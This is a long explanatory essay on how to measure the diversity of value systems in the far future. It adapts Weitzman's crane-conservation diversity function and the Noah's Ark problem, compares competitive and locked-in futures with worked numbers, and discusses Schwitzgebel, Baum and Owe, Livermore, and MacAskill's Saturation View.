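In a hypothetical future, half of all humans support value system A and the other half support D. A's supporters own 80 percent of the resources and run so many happy digital minds that A accounts for 99 percent of all minds. Every mind has one vote in a common parliament, which decides everything by majority.

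| What the share measures | A | D | Effective number (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| All minds | 99% | 1% | 1.02 |
| Resources | 80% | 20% | 1.47 |
| Decision power | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Counting minds is natural if diversity matters because of the people who hold the values. But someone must decide which machines have minds, and A could increase its share by running more copies.

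Resources are harder to inflate and better reflect what the future physically contains. However, measuring control by resources favors value systems that want a lot. A contemplative order content with one planet would have a negligible share of a galaxy's resources, even though it had everything it wanted.

Decision power is closest to what we usually mean by control, but it is hard to divide into fractions. A party with 51 percent of the votes may decide everything, or it may let the other side run its own temples. Rulers may also have different values from the people they rule. If a few priests of value system D rule a billion unbelievers, D's share is large when measured by decision power but tiny when measured by number of adherents.

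The best measure for comparing what different futures would be like is probably the fraction of resources whose use each value system determines. D would get credit for the temples it runs even if parliament could close them, but not for land it owns and A manages. This measure gives an oppressed population no weight, so anyone who uses it should report the shares of minds as well.

### Whether a small enclave is enough

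If D survives only in an enclave that controls 1 percent of the future, Weitzman's function counts D as fully preserved, while Rao's measure counts it as almost entirely lost.

One argument for full credit is that the enclave keeps D available, since people can still study the sacred order, join it and perhaps spread it again. Stirling notes that abundance can be irrelevant to an interest in genetic diversity, because germplasm, such as stored seeds, can reproduce.

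Shares also ignore absolute size. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change, because the proportions stay the same. Likewise, D's 1 percent counts the same whether the future consists of one village or a galaxy. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, D's enclave would have a billion of them, and it would be strange to call a civilization of that size a remnant.

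An enclave may be too small to last. Stirling objects that measures based only on disparity don't distinguish viable populations from nonviable ones. Including probabilities of survival can correct for this, but even an enclave that is certain to survive might be a poor way to preserve a value system.

How much an enclave reduces a value system's loss depends on what that value system requires. In the stipulated table of losses, D loses 8 out of 10 if A's ideal future comes about. If that loss shrinks in proportion to D's share, an enclave with 1 percent of the world reduces it only to about 7.9, because D's ideal is a world devoted to the sacred order and the other 99 percent is not. With an enclave of the same size, a value system that only requires its own adherents to live in a certain way might lose almost nothing. Giving both enclaves the same credit would ignore this difference.

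Full credit also rewards tokenism. The authority that gives three value systems a few villages each gets the maximum Weitzman score while leaving A in control of almost everything. In some of those villages, residents might do little more than perform the old rites for visitors. A minimum size would exclude the worst cases. It should be absolute, and large enough for adherents to raise a new generation, argue about their doctrine and act on it. This would include a monastery planet but exclude a temple that A's historians maintain.

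Above that minimum, how much credit an enclave should get depends partly on whether shares can change later. In a competitive future, D could grow from 1 percent to 30, whereas an extinct value system might never return, so there is a good case for a low q. If the shares are fixed forever, the enclave can never grow, so the comparison with stored seeds fails and a higher q is more reasonable, unless D's values concern only what happens within its own borders.

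## Comparing two futures when survival is uncertain

The scores so far assume that we know which value systems a future contains. For a competitive future, the most anyone could offer is an estimate of how likely each one is to survive. Expected diversity turns such estimates into a single score:

E[V] = the sum of P(Q) V(Q) over all sets Q,

where P(Q) is the probability that the value systems in Q survive and all the others die out. An empty future has a diversity of zero. If A is certain to survive and D has an even chance, the future scores 20 half the time and 10 the other half, so its expected diversity is 15.

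### Fifteen cranes

Weitzman devised this calculation for his crane study. Each of the fifteen species either survives or dies out in the wild, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. He assumed that each species' fate is independent of the others', so the probability of a pattern follows from the specialists' estimates of each species' chance of extinction within 50 years. He multiplied each pattern's probability by its diversity, calculated from the DNA distances, and added up the results. He repeated this for later dates at 50-year intervals and combined the totals using a discount rate of 2.5 percent a year. At that rate, diversity 50 years from now counts 29 percent as much as diversity today, and diversity in 100 years counts 8 percent as much.

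Weitzman wanted to know which cranes are most worth protecting. For each species, he calculated how much expected diversity would rise if its chance of extinction fell slightly, and how much it would rise if the species became completely safe. He scaled each set of gains to add up to 100 across the fifteen species. Here are the results for seven of them.

| Crane | Chance of extinction in 50 years | Gain from slightly better odds | Gain from complete safety |
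|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 0.06 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 0.01 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 0.35 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 0.19 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 0.35 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 0.29 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Eurasian | 0.02 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The whooping crane is one of the two most endangered crane species, but slightly improving its odds of survival would add less expected diversity than doing the same for eleven of the others. It has several close relatives, including the very secure Eurasian crane, so most of what it contributes to crane diversity would probably survive its extinction. The sandhill crane is the safest species, but slightly improving its odds would add the second most expected diversity because it has no close relative.

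The strangest result involves the two crowned cranes, which are close relatives and almost equally distant from the other thirteen species. The black crowned crane was about three times as likely to die out as the grey, yet expected diversity would rise if we could move 0.01 of survival probability from the black to the grey. The chance that both survive would fall from 0.7614 to 0.76, and the chance that both die out would fall from 0.0114 to 0.01. Both chances would fall by 0.0014, but losing both cranes would end a whole lineage, which is much worse than losing one of them.

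The reason is in the family tree, where each crowned crane has its own branch about 86 units long and the two share a stem of roughly 290. Saving one species makes a difference to the stem only if the other dies out, which has a 19 percent chance of happening for the black crowned crane and a 6 percent chance for the grey. Over a single period, a unit of survival probability is therefore worth about 86 + 0.19 × 290 = 141 for the grey crane and 86 + 0.06 × 290 = 103 for the black one. Weitzman notes that a longer horizon strengthens the effect, since the endangered species is less likely to survive to act as a backup.

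This advice assumes that raising survival probability by a given amount costs the same for both cranes. It is usually easier to reduce a high risk by 0.01 than a low one. If the reduction achieved by a given amount of spending is proportional to the size of the risk, the last column of the table gives the right priorities, and the black crowned crane comes before the grey. The Siberian crane comes first by a wide margin because it is both very endangered and distinctive. Weitzman had no firm data on costs and thought this column was the most useful guide without them.

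Some of the estimates went out of date quickly. BirdLife International's *Grey Crowned Crane Balearica regulorum* puts the species at over 100,000 birds in 1985 and about a third as many in 2024. The species moved from Least Concern on the Red List of threatened species in 2008 to Endangered in 2012. The black crowned crane is in the less severe category of Vulnerable, according to the International Crane Foundation's *Conservation Status of Cranes* (2025). If these categories reflect the two species' chances of extinction, Weitzman's argument for helping the safer crane now applies to the black crowned crane.

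The wild whooping crane flock has grown from about 150 birds at the time of Weitzman's study to an estimated 540 in the winter of 2025–26, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026). None of the fifteen species has died out in the wild. Weitzman's probabilities imply about a 19 percent chance of this outcome by 2025, so it is only weak evidence that the specialists were too pessimistic. But if estimates for fifteen well-studied birds can go out of date within 20 years, estimates for value systems over thousands of years deserve very little trust.

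### Noah's Ark

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, brought costs into the calculation. Noah has a limited budget, and taking a species aboard the ark means paying for a project that raises its chance of survival. Species board in order of

(distinctiveness + direct value) × gain in survival probability / cost.

Distinctiveness is the expected diversity that a species adds per unit of survival probability when nothing is protected. Direct value measures, in the same units, benefits other than diversity, such as a bird's beauty or the truth of a value system.

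This ranking is an approximation, but Weitzman also proved that the exact best policy gives some species full protection and the rest the minimum, with at most one species in between.

Suppose A and B are the only value systems, neither would survive without help, and a planner can divide a total survival probability of 1 between them. If each gets an independent 0.5, there is a 25 percent chance that both survive, for a diversity score of 12, and a 50 percent chance that only one survives, for a score of 10. Expected diversity is therefore 8. Giving everything to A guarantees a score of 10, which is better because A and B mostly care about the same things, and saving A preserves those things for certain. With A and D, which have nothing in common, both policies give an expected diversity of 10.

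Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* describes a more extreme case from Weitzman's paper, in which one species has a 0.99 chance of survival, another has 0.01, and the same money could raise either chance by 0.01. The money should go to the safer species. If the two species were A and B, helping the safer one would add almost five times as much expected diversity as helping the other.

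The proof assumes that each additional unit of safety costs the same. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, cite evidence that for threatened Australian birds this cost rises as the chance of extinction approaches zero. If the last few points of safety for A are very expensive, spending that money on B can be better. They also report that the criterion has changed some conservation spending, for example in New Zealand.

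### Competition against lock-in

Now suppose that A, B, C and D compete, and survive independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1. These numbers are invented to illustrate a competition that favors value systems concerned with how well lives go in total and disadvantages those that refuse to do certain things to win.

Because the distances fit a tree, we can find the expected diversity without going through all sixteen patterns of survival. A branch survives if at least one of the value systems descended from it does, so we multiply each branch's length by its chance of surviving and add the results.

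| Branch | Length | Chance of survival | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| B's own | 2 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| Shared by A and B | 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 |
| C's own | 6 | 0.3 | 1.80 |
| Shared by A, B and C | 4 | 0.993 | 3.97 |
| D's own | 10 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| **Total** | **28** | | **14.33** |

The stem shared by A and B has a 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 chance of being lost, and the stem shared by A, B and C has a 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 chance.

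The competitive future therefore has an expected diversity of about 14.3. A locked-in future with A alone scores 10, and one that protects A and D scores 20. On average, 2.2 value systems survive the competition, slightly more than the two that the authority protects, but the survivors are usually less diverse than A and D. The most likely result, with a probability of 51 percent, is that only A and B survive, for a score of 12. The competitive future has only a 9 percent chance of scoring more than 20.

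Whether lock-in reduces diversity thus depends on what the authority would protect. If it would protect either A alone or both A and D, lock-in has higher expected diversity than competition when the chance of its protecting both is above 43 percent. The comparison also assumes that the authority never fails. If its collapse would destroy both A and D, a 28 percent chance of collapse would cancel its advantage over competition.

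The competitive future's score is much more sensitive to D's chance of survival than to A's. Adding 0.1 to D's chance raises the score by 1 point, while adding 0.1 to A's raises it by 0.27. D's chance would have to be about 0.67 for the competitive future to match the one that protects A and D. If time to improve the estimates is limited, it therefore makes sense to start with D's.

Dependence between A and B makes less difference. Suppose each still has a 0.9 chance of survival, but either both survive or both die out, perhaps because they share an economy. The chance that both die out rises from 0.01 to 0.1. The expected length of the stem they share drops to 3.6, that of the stem they share with C drops to 3.72, and the total drops to about 13.7. If A and B never died out together, the total would be 14.4. If A and D always survived or died out together, the expected score wouldn't change,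 because they share no branch, but very high and very low scores would be more likely.

The starting value can now affect which future scores higher, because there is a 0.6 percent chance that all four value systems die out. If the starting value were above about 700 instead of 10, A alone would score higher than the competitive future, because ensuring that something survives would outweigh everything else. Anyone using expected diversity to compare futures with different risks of total extinction should choose the starting value with this in mind.

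### Old values and new ones

The comparison so far leaves out any new value systems that competition might produce. Suppose competition has a 0.6 chance of producing one, N, at distance 10 from the other four. N adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 points, which raises the competitive future's score to about 20.3, just above the score of the locked-in future that protects A and D.

But competition still preserves no more of what exists now. It is better to report the two parts separately.

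| Future | Old diversity preserved | New diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, with N possible | 14.3 | 6 | 20.3 |
| Locked-in, with A and D | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Locked-in, with A alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The original four value systems have 28 points of diversity. The authority that protects A and D preserves 71 percent of that diversity, and competition is expected to preserve 51 percent. On this measure, someone who only wants to preserve existing values should prefer the locked-in future. Someone who values new diversity less than old should usually prefer it too, because the competitive future scores higher only if a point of new diversity is worth at least 94 percent of a point of old.

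The result also depends on how different N is from the other systems. If N were a variant of A and B, at distance 2 from both, it would add only about 1.2 points. The authority protecting A and D could also allow some novelty. If it gave new communities enough freedom to produce a system like N with a probability of just 0.1, its future would score 21, again the higher of the two.

A value system can also be partly old and partly new. Suppose D dies out but leaves a reformed version that keeps 7 of the 10 points of commitments on D's branch and replaces the other 3 with new ones. In the attribute model, 7 points count as preserved and 3 as new. This seems more accurate than treating the reformed system as entirely old or entirely new.

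### Conversion and drift

People can change their values, whereas a whooping crane can't become a Eurasian crane. Institutions can also outlive the values they were founded on. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 after heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A count of surviving churches would not show this change, so the survival probabilities have to be for values rather than institutions.

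Suppose all four traditions are certain to survive, but centuries of trade and imitation shrink every distance between them to a tenth of its original value. This future would score 10 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 11.8, less than the 14.3 for the future in which C and D will probably die out. An analyst who estimated only whether each tradition would survive would have scored this future at the full 28.

Values can also drift apart. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same place and walk 10 meters are still close together, but after 100 miles they may be very far apart. It also argues that people who value pleasure and people who value satisfying preferences favor similar things today, such as good health, but that advanced technology would let them pursue very different lives. For example, the most pleasurable life might be undifferentiated bliss with hardly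 any preferences to satisfy.

If that is right, a distance of 2 between A and B may be much too small for the far future. If they were 6 apart, as far as each is from C, the competitive future would score about 17.6. This changes the score much more than linking their fates does, so the distance between the two likely survivors deserves more attention than the correlation between them.

### Conquest, dependence and bargaining

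Value systems also affect one another's chances of survival. Courtois and colleagues extend the Noah's Ark criterion to species whose survival is linked in this way. In their model, protecting one species raises or lowers the survival probabilities of others by fixed proportions, and each species gets credit for all the survival that protecting it brings about.

Interactions between value systems could change the priorities in the competitive future. Without interactions, a unit of survival probability is worth 10 points for D, 6.04 for C and 2.68 for A or B, so D comes first if all of them cost the same to protect. But D's adherents may depend on the religious freedom that C's supporters defend. If adding 0.1 to C's chance of survival also added 0.05 to D's, protecting C would be worth 6.04 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.04 points per unit, and C would come first.

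D's adherents might not help C in return. Suppose a stronger D would persecute unbelievers, so that adding 0.1 to D's chance of survival also took 0.05 from C's. Counting the effects in both directions, protecting C is then worth about 8.8 per unit and protecting D about 5.6. Similarly, in the predator and prey case in Courtois and colleagues, protecting the prey can be the better choice under the model because the predator lives on it.

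The best policy in their model is still all-or-nothing. *An Interior Optimal Species Preservation Policy for the Two Types' Symbiotic Noah Ark* (Shamir, 2011) shows that splitting the budget can be best if one species can't survive without another. Shamir's example is a mushroom that grows only on the roots of pine trees. When splitting is best, more than half of the budget should go to the pines, at least under the kinds of costs Shamir considers.

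To apply this to value systems, suppose D survives only in monasteries that live on gifts from A's civilization. Fully protecting A would take the whole budget, while fully protecting the monasteries for as long as A lasts would cost half of it. Spending everything on A gives an expected diversity of 10. Spending three quarters on A and a quarter on the monasteries gives A a 0.75 chance of survival and D a 0.5 chance if A survives, so expected diversity is 7.5 + 3.75 = 11.25. The split is better because D's survival adds 10 points that A can't supply, although D can survive only if A does.

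Unlike cranes, groups with different values can bargain, and these models leave that out. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group gets nearly everything it wants. A deal like this could let D survive in a competitive future even if its supporters would lose any war. If such deals raised D's chance of survival above 67 percent, competition would preserve at least as much diversity as the authority that protects A and D.

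Bargaining may be harder between people with similar value systems. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have less to gain from trading with each other than either has from trading with Claudia. Supporters of A and B could therefore compete fiercely for the same resources even though the distance between A and B is small, while supporters of D want only a few holy planets.

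Bargaining can also reduce diversity. Forethought warns that a group could extort resources by threatening to do things another group considers terrible, and that a majority could ban activities that only a minority values. Even without conflict, some value systems would grow faster than others. People who care about the distant future may save more and have more children, so their share of people and wealth would rise. The survival probabilities in the example therefore depend partly on how each value system leads its adherents to act and partly on the rules under which they compete.

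### When to measure

Weitzman's cranes face the same risks in every 50-year period. Suppose that the competition works the same way, with the probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 applying afresh in each 1,000-year period, and that no new value systems appear.

| Years from now | Competitive | Locked-in, A alone | Locked-in, A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 11.6 | 10 | 20 |
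| 4,000 | 9.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 |

Competition does better than a lock-in of A alone in a snapshot after 1,000 years, but worse in one after 4,000 years. There is no obvious date to choose, so an analyst should report snapshots at several dates.

A discounted sum avoids choosing one date, but the result then depends on the discount rate much as it would have depended on the date. If each period counted 29 percent as much as the one before, as in the crane study, the competitive future would have a weighted average of 13.4, higher than that of A alone. If each period counted 80 percent as much, the average would be 9.9, slightly lower than that of A alone. Weitzman's annual rate of 2.5 percent would give diversity 1,000 years from now about one fifty-billionth of the weight it has today. This may be reasonable for a conservation budget, but it makes the very long run irrelevant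 to a comparison meant to address it. With no discounting, the total for either locked-in future is infinite, so one would have to compare averages instead.

The remaining option is to compare only the permanent end states. If the competitive future never produces anything new, its end state is empty, because even a small risk of extinction eventually eliminates every value system. The locked-in futures keep their scores only because we assumed that they carry no risk. If the authority had a 1 percent chance in each period of a collapse that destroyed everything, its chance of lasting 69 periods would be only about 50 percent. A fair comparison should allow for failure in both kinds of future.

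New value systems can change the end state. Suppose each period has a 0.6 chance of producing one, always at distance 10 from everything else, and each new system has a 10 percent chance of dying out in every later period. In the long run, an average of six new systems would exist at a time, for a score of 60. If the chance of dying out were 50 percent, the average would be 1.2 and the score 12. A, B, C and D would be gone in either case. The long-run diversity of a competitive future therefore depends on how quickly it creates and destroys value systems, and hardly at all on which ones it started with.

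Unlike an extinct crane species, an extinct value system can come back if its books survive and someone finds them convincing. If a value system had a 1 percent chance of dying out in each period when it was alive and a 1 percent chance of revival in each period when it was extinct, it would exist about half the time in the long run. D could then keep about 5 of its 10 points indefinitely, as long as the books survived.

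## Whether a higher diversity score makes a future better

Suppose a fifth value system, X, prizes cruelty and ranks a future higher the more others suffer. X ranks futures in nearly the opposite order to A. A complete reversal of A's ranking of the six futures has a Kendall distance of 15 from A. To keep the distances on a tree, let X be 15 away from B, C and D as well.

A and X together then score 25, more than A and D (20) or A, B and C (18). Adding X to the original four raises the score from 28 to 43. An authority that could keep only two value systems and wanted only a high score would keep X and any one of the others.

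### Three ways to handle bad value systems

One response is to exclude bad value systems before calculating anything. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Schwitzgebel discusses a draft paper in which Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen defend moral diversity "within reason", which excludes Nazis. This filter requires people to agree only on which value systems are unacceptable. Supporters of A and D could both exclude X and still think each other badly mistaken.

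But a filter can change which future scores higher. If A's supporters also exclude D as fanatical, the locked-in future with A and D falls from 20 to 10, below the competitive future with A, B and C at 18. The most extreme system that passes the filter also tends to add the most to the score. A system that delights in watching suffering but forbids causing it might be 14 away from everything else, so it would add 14 points if the filter allowed it and none if it didn't. With the attribute model, one can filter individual commitments instead of whole systems. X's supporters may also prize courage and craftsmanship, and those could keep their weight while the delight in suffering gets none.

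Another response is to weight value systems by merit. On a tree, we can multiply each branch's length by the merit of the best surviving system descended from it. Here are the results for two invented judges, who assign merits from 0 to 1.

| Judge | Merit of A | B | C | D | A and D | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 18 |
| Supporter of A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | 15.4 |
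| Supporter of D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 | 6.6 |

The judges disagree about which future is better because they disagree about ethics. Merit weights require much more than a filter does, because someone has to say how good each value system is.

The remaining response is to keep the diversity score unchanged and add it to the value of other goods, as Weitzman suggested for the direct benefits of cranes, "however appraised". If X's supporters would do harm equivalent to 100 points, their survival adds 15 points of diversity but lowers the total by 85.

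Baum and Owe respond similarly to Mathieu Bouville's observation that imprisoning more women would make prisons more diverse. They agree that other values can outweigh diversity, but point out that this doesn't show diversity has no value.

The phrase "however appraised" allows for a large disagreement, because X's supporters would count suffering as a benefit. Addition also implies that X would improve the future by 15 points if its supporters never hurt anyone, perhaps because they are too weak or because fiction satisfies them. Someone who finds this unacceptable presumably thinks that cruel values are bad even when nobody acts on them, and can subtract points for them directly.

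Addition seems the best of these responses because it keeps judgments about merit separate from judgments about distance. But all three require someone to decide which values are good, and the diversity function provides no basis for that decision.

### Valuing views that one thinks are mistaken

Moral diversity differs from a diversity of crane species, which people can be glad of without thinking that any species is wrong. Baum and Owe point out that moral views often include views about what is intrinsically valuable, meaning valuable in itself. Valuing moral diversity for its own sake therefore means valuing the existence of different views about what is valuable. Someone confident in one of those views will think that people who hold the others are pursuing bad or second-rate ends.

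A supporter of D could, without contradiction, think that A is false and still be glad that some people believe it. But if unbelief is itself an evil according to D, its supporters can't consistently be glad that others believe A. Valuing moral diversity is therefore itself a moral commitment, which some value systems include and others reject.

Schwitzgebel defends this commitment by imagining a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects readers to hope that it has varied life, and that some of its inhabitants can tell jokes and wonder about the stars. He then asks whether readers would hope that everyone there shares the same values, and expects them to say no. He admits that he is vividly describing something he hopes readers already accept, rather than arguing for it.

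He argues against making an exception for ethics because many moral questions have no single best answer, and because people's moral values are inseparable from the rest of their lives, so a civil rights lawyer, an athlete and a farmer will care about different things. A reader objects in a comment on the essay that if it is wrong to pull the lever in some version of the trolley problem (where pulling it kills one person to save several), it is odd to prefer a world where some people pull it and others don't. The reader suggests that moral correctness should take priority over diversity.

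Schwitzgebel's first reason answers this only for questions that really have no best answer. His second reason may support a narrower kind of diversity than Weitzman's function would measure, since the lawyer and the farmer could share one value system and devote themselves to different parts of it.

### The capsule, the box and the genie

Baum and Owe use three thought experiments to examine whether diversity of any kind has intrinsic value, and how much.

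In Baum and Owe's first thought experiment, the universe is about to end, and humanity can save three objects in a space capsule. Nobody will ever see or use them. Baum and Owe would save a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups. This preference might only reflect a wish to commemorate humanity, so they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", which we know only to be different from one another. They would still choose one of each, and would hope for one of each if a random process made the selection. They conclude that diversity has intrinsic value in at least some cases.

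They would also prefer passengers with diverse moral views, though they note that such views may matter little in a capsule. Value systems guide action, so they matter most when people have the power to act on them. Passengers in the capsule lack that power, so the case tests only whether we want different views to exist, and we could want that without wanting X to run a galaxy.

The second thought experiment is a box that maximizes the diversity of whatever we put into it and changes nothing else. Baum and Owe tentatively favor maximizing diversity, though they see the appeal of the idea that a moderate amount is best and anything more is just a mess. They suspect that this idea appeals to us for aesthetic reasons, because too much variety stops real ecosystems and societies from working, or because our minds can't grasp very complex collections.

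However, they would choose 80 to 90 types for 100 objects, so that some types could be more common than others, because they want variety in the overall pattern as well as in its parts. This choice would not maximize Weitzman diversity, which is always highest when all 100 objects are of distinct types.

It is also hard to imagine putting humanity's values in the box. If everyone came out with a different value system, they would act differently, so much besides diversity would change.

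In the last case, a genie will rearrange the whole cosmos in the morally best way. If well-being is what matters, the best arrangement might be a single pattern of matter that produces well-being very efficiently, repeated everywhere. More diversity would then mean less well-being. Baum and Owe disagree about this trade-off. One would use diversity only to break ties between arrangements that are otherwise equally good, while the other would give up some well-being for it, but not much.

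If diversity scores should only break ties, as one author holds, they would almost never affect which future is better, because two whole futures would hardly ever be exactly equal in everything else.

### Varied lives instead of varied values

In a cosmos tiled with one pattern, everyone would live the same life. Perhaps this seems wrong because the lives are the same, rather than because the values are. Livermore bases his case for varied experience on this idea, and calls his theory "heteric welfarism", from the Greek for "different". In this theory, values matter only through the experiences they lead to.

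Livermore's main example is the choice between many copied space colonies and fewer unique ones. He stipulates that the copied colonies would contain more total well-being, even allowing for the risk that one disaster could destroy them all. If the unique colonies still seem better in some respect, Livermore thinks the reason is the variety of the lives in them. It can't be insurance against disaster, because the total already accounts for that risk, or the colonists' feelings, because they don't mind being near-copies.

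Experiences raise a similar problem, because an unusual agony would add to their variety. A theory that valued all variety could imply that it is better for a person to suffer in an unusual way than to live a good but ordinary life. Livermore therefore counts only variety among positive experiences, and treats suffering as equally bad whether it is common or rare. This filter needs less agreement than a filter on value systems, because nearly everyone can recognize agony as bad, whatever they think of pleasure or sacred orders.

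In Livermore's most troubling case, a doctor can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous culture. Diversity gives the doctor a reason to save the small group, which seems to conflict with treating people as equals. Livermore considers whether everyone might agree to such a policy in advance, as a kind of insurance, but he can't see why people would want compensation for having rare experiences. He concludes that equal respect may outweigh diversity here. He thinks diversity is more likely to prevail when the treatment being rationed is for infertility, since the choice then mainly affects who will exist.

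The problem is worse when we apply Weitzman's function to value systems. If the patients are D's last hundred supporters and a hundred of A's billions of supporters, saving D's supporters adds 10 points to the diversity score and saving A's adds none. But saving just one of D's supporters would also add 10 points, so the score gives no reason to save the other 99.

### The Saturation View

Forethought's *The Saturation View* is more formal. MacAskill wrote it in April 2026 and is developing it with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts from two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

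MacAskill thinks that Variety is better than Homogeneity, but most theories of population ethics imply the opposite. Suppose we raise everyone in Variety to the level of the best-off person. The result is better than Variety, because nearly everyone is better off and no one is worse off. It also has the same number of people at each level of well-being as Homogeneity. On theories that rank outcomes by those numbers alone, the two are equally good, so Homogeneity is better than Variety. To avoid this conclusion, a theory has to rank outcomes partly by what lives are like, as well as by how good they are.

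The Saturation View uses a map of types of experience, on which similar types lie close together. Each good experience adds its welfare to its own type and to nearby ones. A concave, bounded function then converts the total welfare at each point into value, so each further unit of welfare there adds less value than the one before, and the value at that point can't exceed a ceiling. The value of a world is the sum of these values over the whole map, minus a similar sum for bad experiences.

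MacAskill illustrates the view with a grid of nine cells, three by three. The middle cell is for experiences that are barely good or barely bad, and the other eight are for stronger ones. A strong experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all the cells that touch it, including diagonally. If a cell receives x units of welfare in total, its value is

φ(x) = x/(x + 1),

which is 0.5 for one unit and 0.75 for three, and never reaches 1. A type in the middle of one side reaches six cells, so a world with only that type always scores below 6, while a varied world can approach 9. The table shows what happens if the same total welfare goes to one such type or equally to all eight strong types.

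| Total welfare | One type | Eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.231 | 0.233 |
| 20 | 4.62 | 6.04 |
| 240 | 5.85 | 8.64 |

Under the Saturation View, variety hardly matters when there is little welfare, but a great deal once a single type is close to its maximum value. A second, identical blissful life is worth nearly as much as the first, whereas a copy adds nothing under Weitzman's function. MacAskill expects copies to lose much of their value only when there are enormous numbers of them.

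### Objections and replies

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and benefits nobody, since no one in the universe enjoys the added variety. MacAskill, in a reply to comments on the draft from Forethought, accepts that variety is a feature of the whole pattern and doesn't benefit anyone. He adds that the principle behind Thornley's objection would also rule out any value in nature, art or knowledge beyond what they do for people.

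MacAskill also compares a world to a life. Few people would choose to repeat their best moment forever, even if they could never get bored. If variety is good within a life, and the boundaries between people aren't morally fundamental, then variety should be good across lives too. The comparison helps, but it is weaker than it looks, because a person who lives a varied life has all of its experiences, while nobody has all the experiences in Variety.

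A reader of Forethought's newsletter gives a more alarming example. If many people have already lived lives of perfect bliss, and nobody has ever eaten anything like an M&M, the view could imply that it is better to give one person an M&M than to give countless more people the same kind of bliss. MacAskill assumes that types saturate slowly, which prevents this in any world remotely like ours, but it remains possible in principle.

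Another reader asks why value should have a ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns without one. MacAskill needs the ceiling to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and to avoid preferring tiny chances of enormous value to a certainty of something very good. Readers who don't mind those implications have less reason to accept a ceiling.

Another objection is that a universe full of copies of one very rich life, with friendship, science, art and everything else worth doing, isn't obviously impoverished. How the Saturation View rates this universe depends on whether it compares experiences or whole lives, the same choice that separates Livermore's Left World from his Right World. MacAskill leans toward experiences, partly because comparing whole lives would favor helping eccentric people over conventional people who are worse off. But if the view compares experiences, copies of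 the rich life cover much of the range of possible experiences, and the view gives less reason to object to a universe of identical people.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* argues that variety creates value through discovery, as people work out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody can map this knowledge in advance. The objection applies equally to a table of distances between value systems, which leaves out every value system that nobody has thought of yet.

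MacAskill considers suffering the most serious difficulty. If bad experiences saturate in the same way as good ones, extra suffering makes little difference to the value of a world that already has a lot of it. In the grid, 6 units of suffering of one type that reaches six cells subtract 3 points in an otherwise empty world. If there are already 594 units of the same type, 6 more subtract only about 0.0006. Adding one barely good life with a welfare of 0.001 would outweigh that loss, provided the world had nothing good in it before. If suffering doesn't saturate, however, tiny probabilities of vast suffering again dominate every decision under this view.

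Researchers also disagree about whether varied suffering is worse than uniform suffering. MacAskill leans toward thinking it is. Baum and Owe tentatively agree, and would rather fill the capsule with three people in the same kind of agony than in three different kinds. Livermore thinks it makes no difference. So even people who value diversity could think the variety of cruelty in a civilization like X makes it worse, or makes no difference.

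### When values and lives come apart

A future can contain many kinds of lives even if everyone has the same values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes hypothetical "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with societies of many kinds of flourishing beings. If everyone were a bodhisattva, there would be only one value system, with a Weitzman diversity of 10. But if they created eight kinds of life, each at distance 10 from the others, the diversity of lives would be 80.

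Diverse values can also lead to similar lives. MacAskill imagines many future beings who each try to make their own life as good as possible and all arrive at the same best life. In the four-system example, supporters of A, B, C and D might all end up as nearly identical soldiers in a long war. Their values would then have a diversity score of 28, but their lives would score only 10.

Heteric welfarism and the Saturation View therefore give no direct support to preserving many value systems. They could even favor a locked-in future if the authority in control valued variety and used its power to create it. MacAskill suggests that beings who value variety could agree to live differently from one another, each accepting a slightly worse life to make the world less uniform. Whether this happens depends on how many of them care about variety, which a Weitzman score for their value systems doesn't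 measure.

Someone who wants to preserve value systems for their own sake needs either arguments like Schwitzgebel's or the claim that holding a different value system is a different experience. Livermore accepts something like this claim for lost religions and worldviews. The claim is plausible for D, whose supporters might experience the whole world as sacred, but much less plausible for A and B.

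### Diversity as a means to something else

Moral diversity could also be useful. Schwitzgebel reports that Bailey and Nguyen argue that a society achieves more when its members care intensely about different things, and that a few unusual moral visions, like those of the first abolitionists, turn out to be advances.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* quantifies benefits of this kind to reach its estimate of 10,000 to 1,000,000 powerholders. It addresses the risk that advanced AI could concentrate power. It assumes that there is a correct moral view, meaning the one its author would endorse on reflection, and that doubling resources can double the value produced according to that view.

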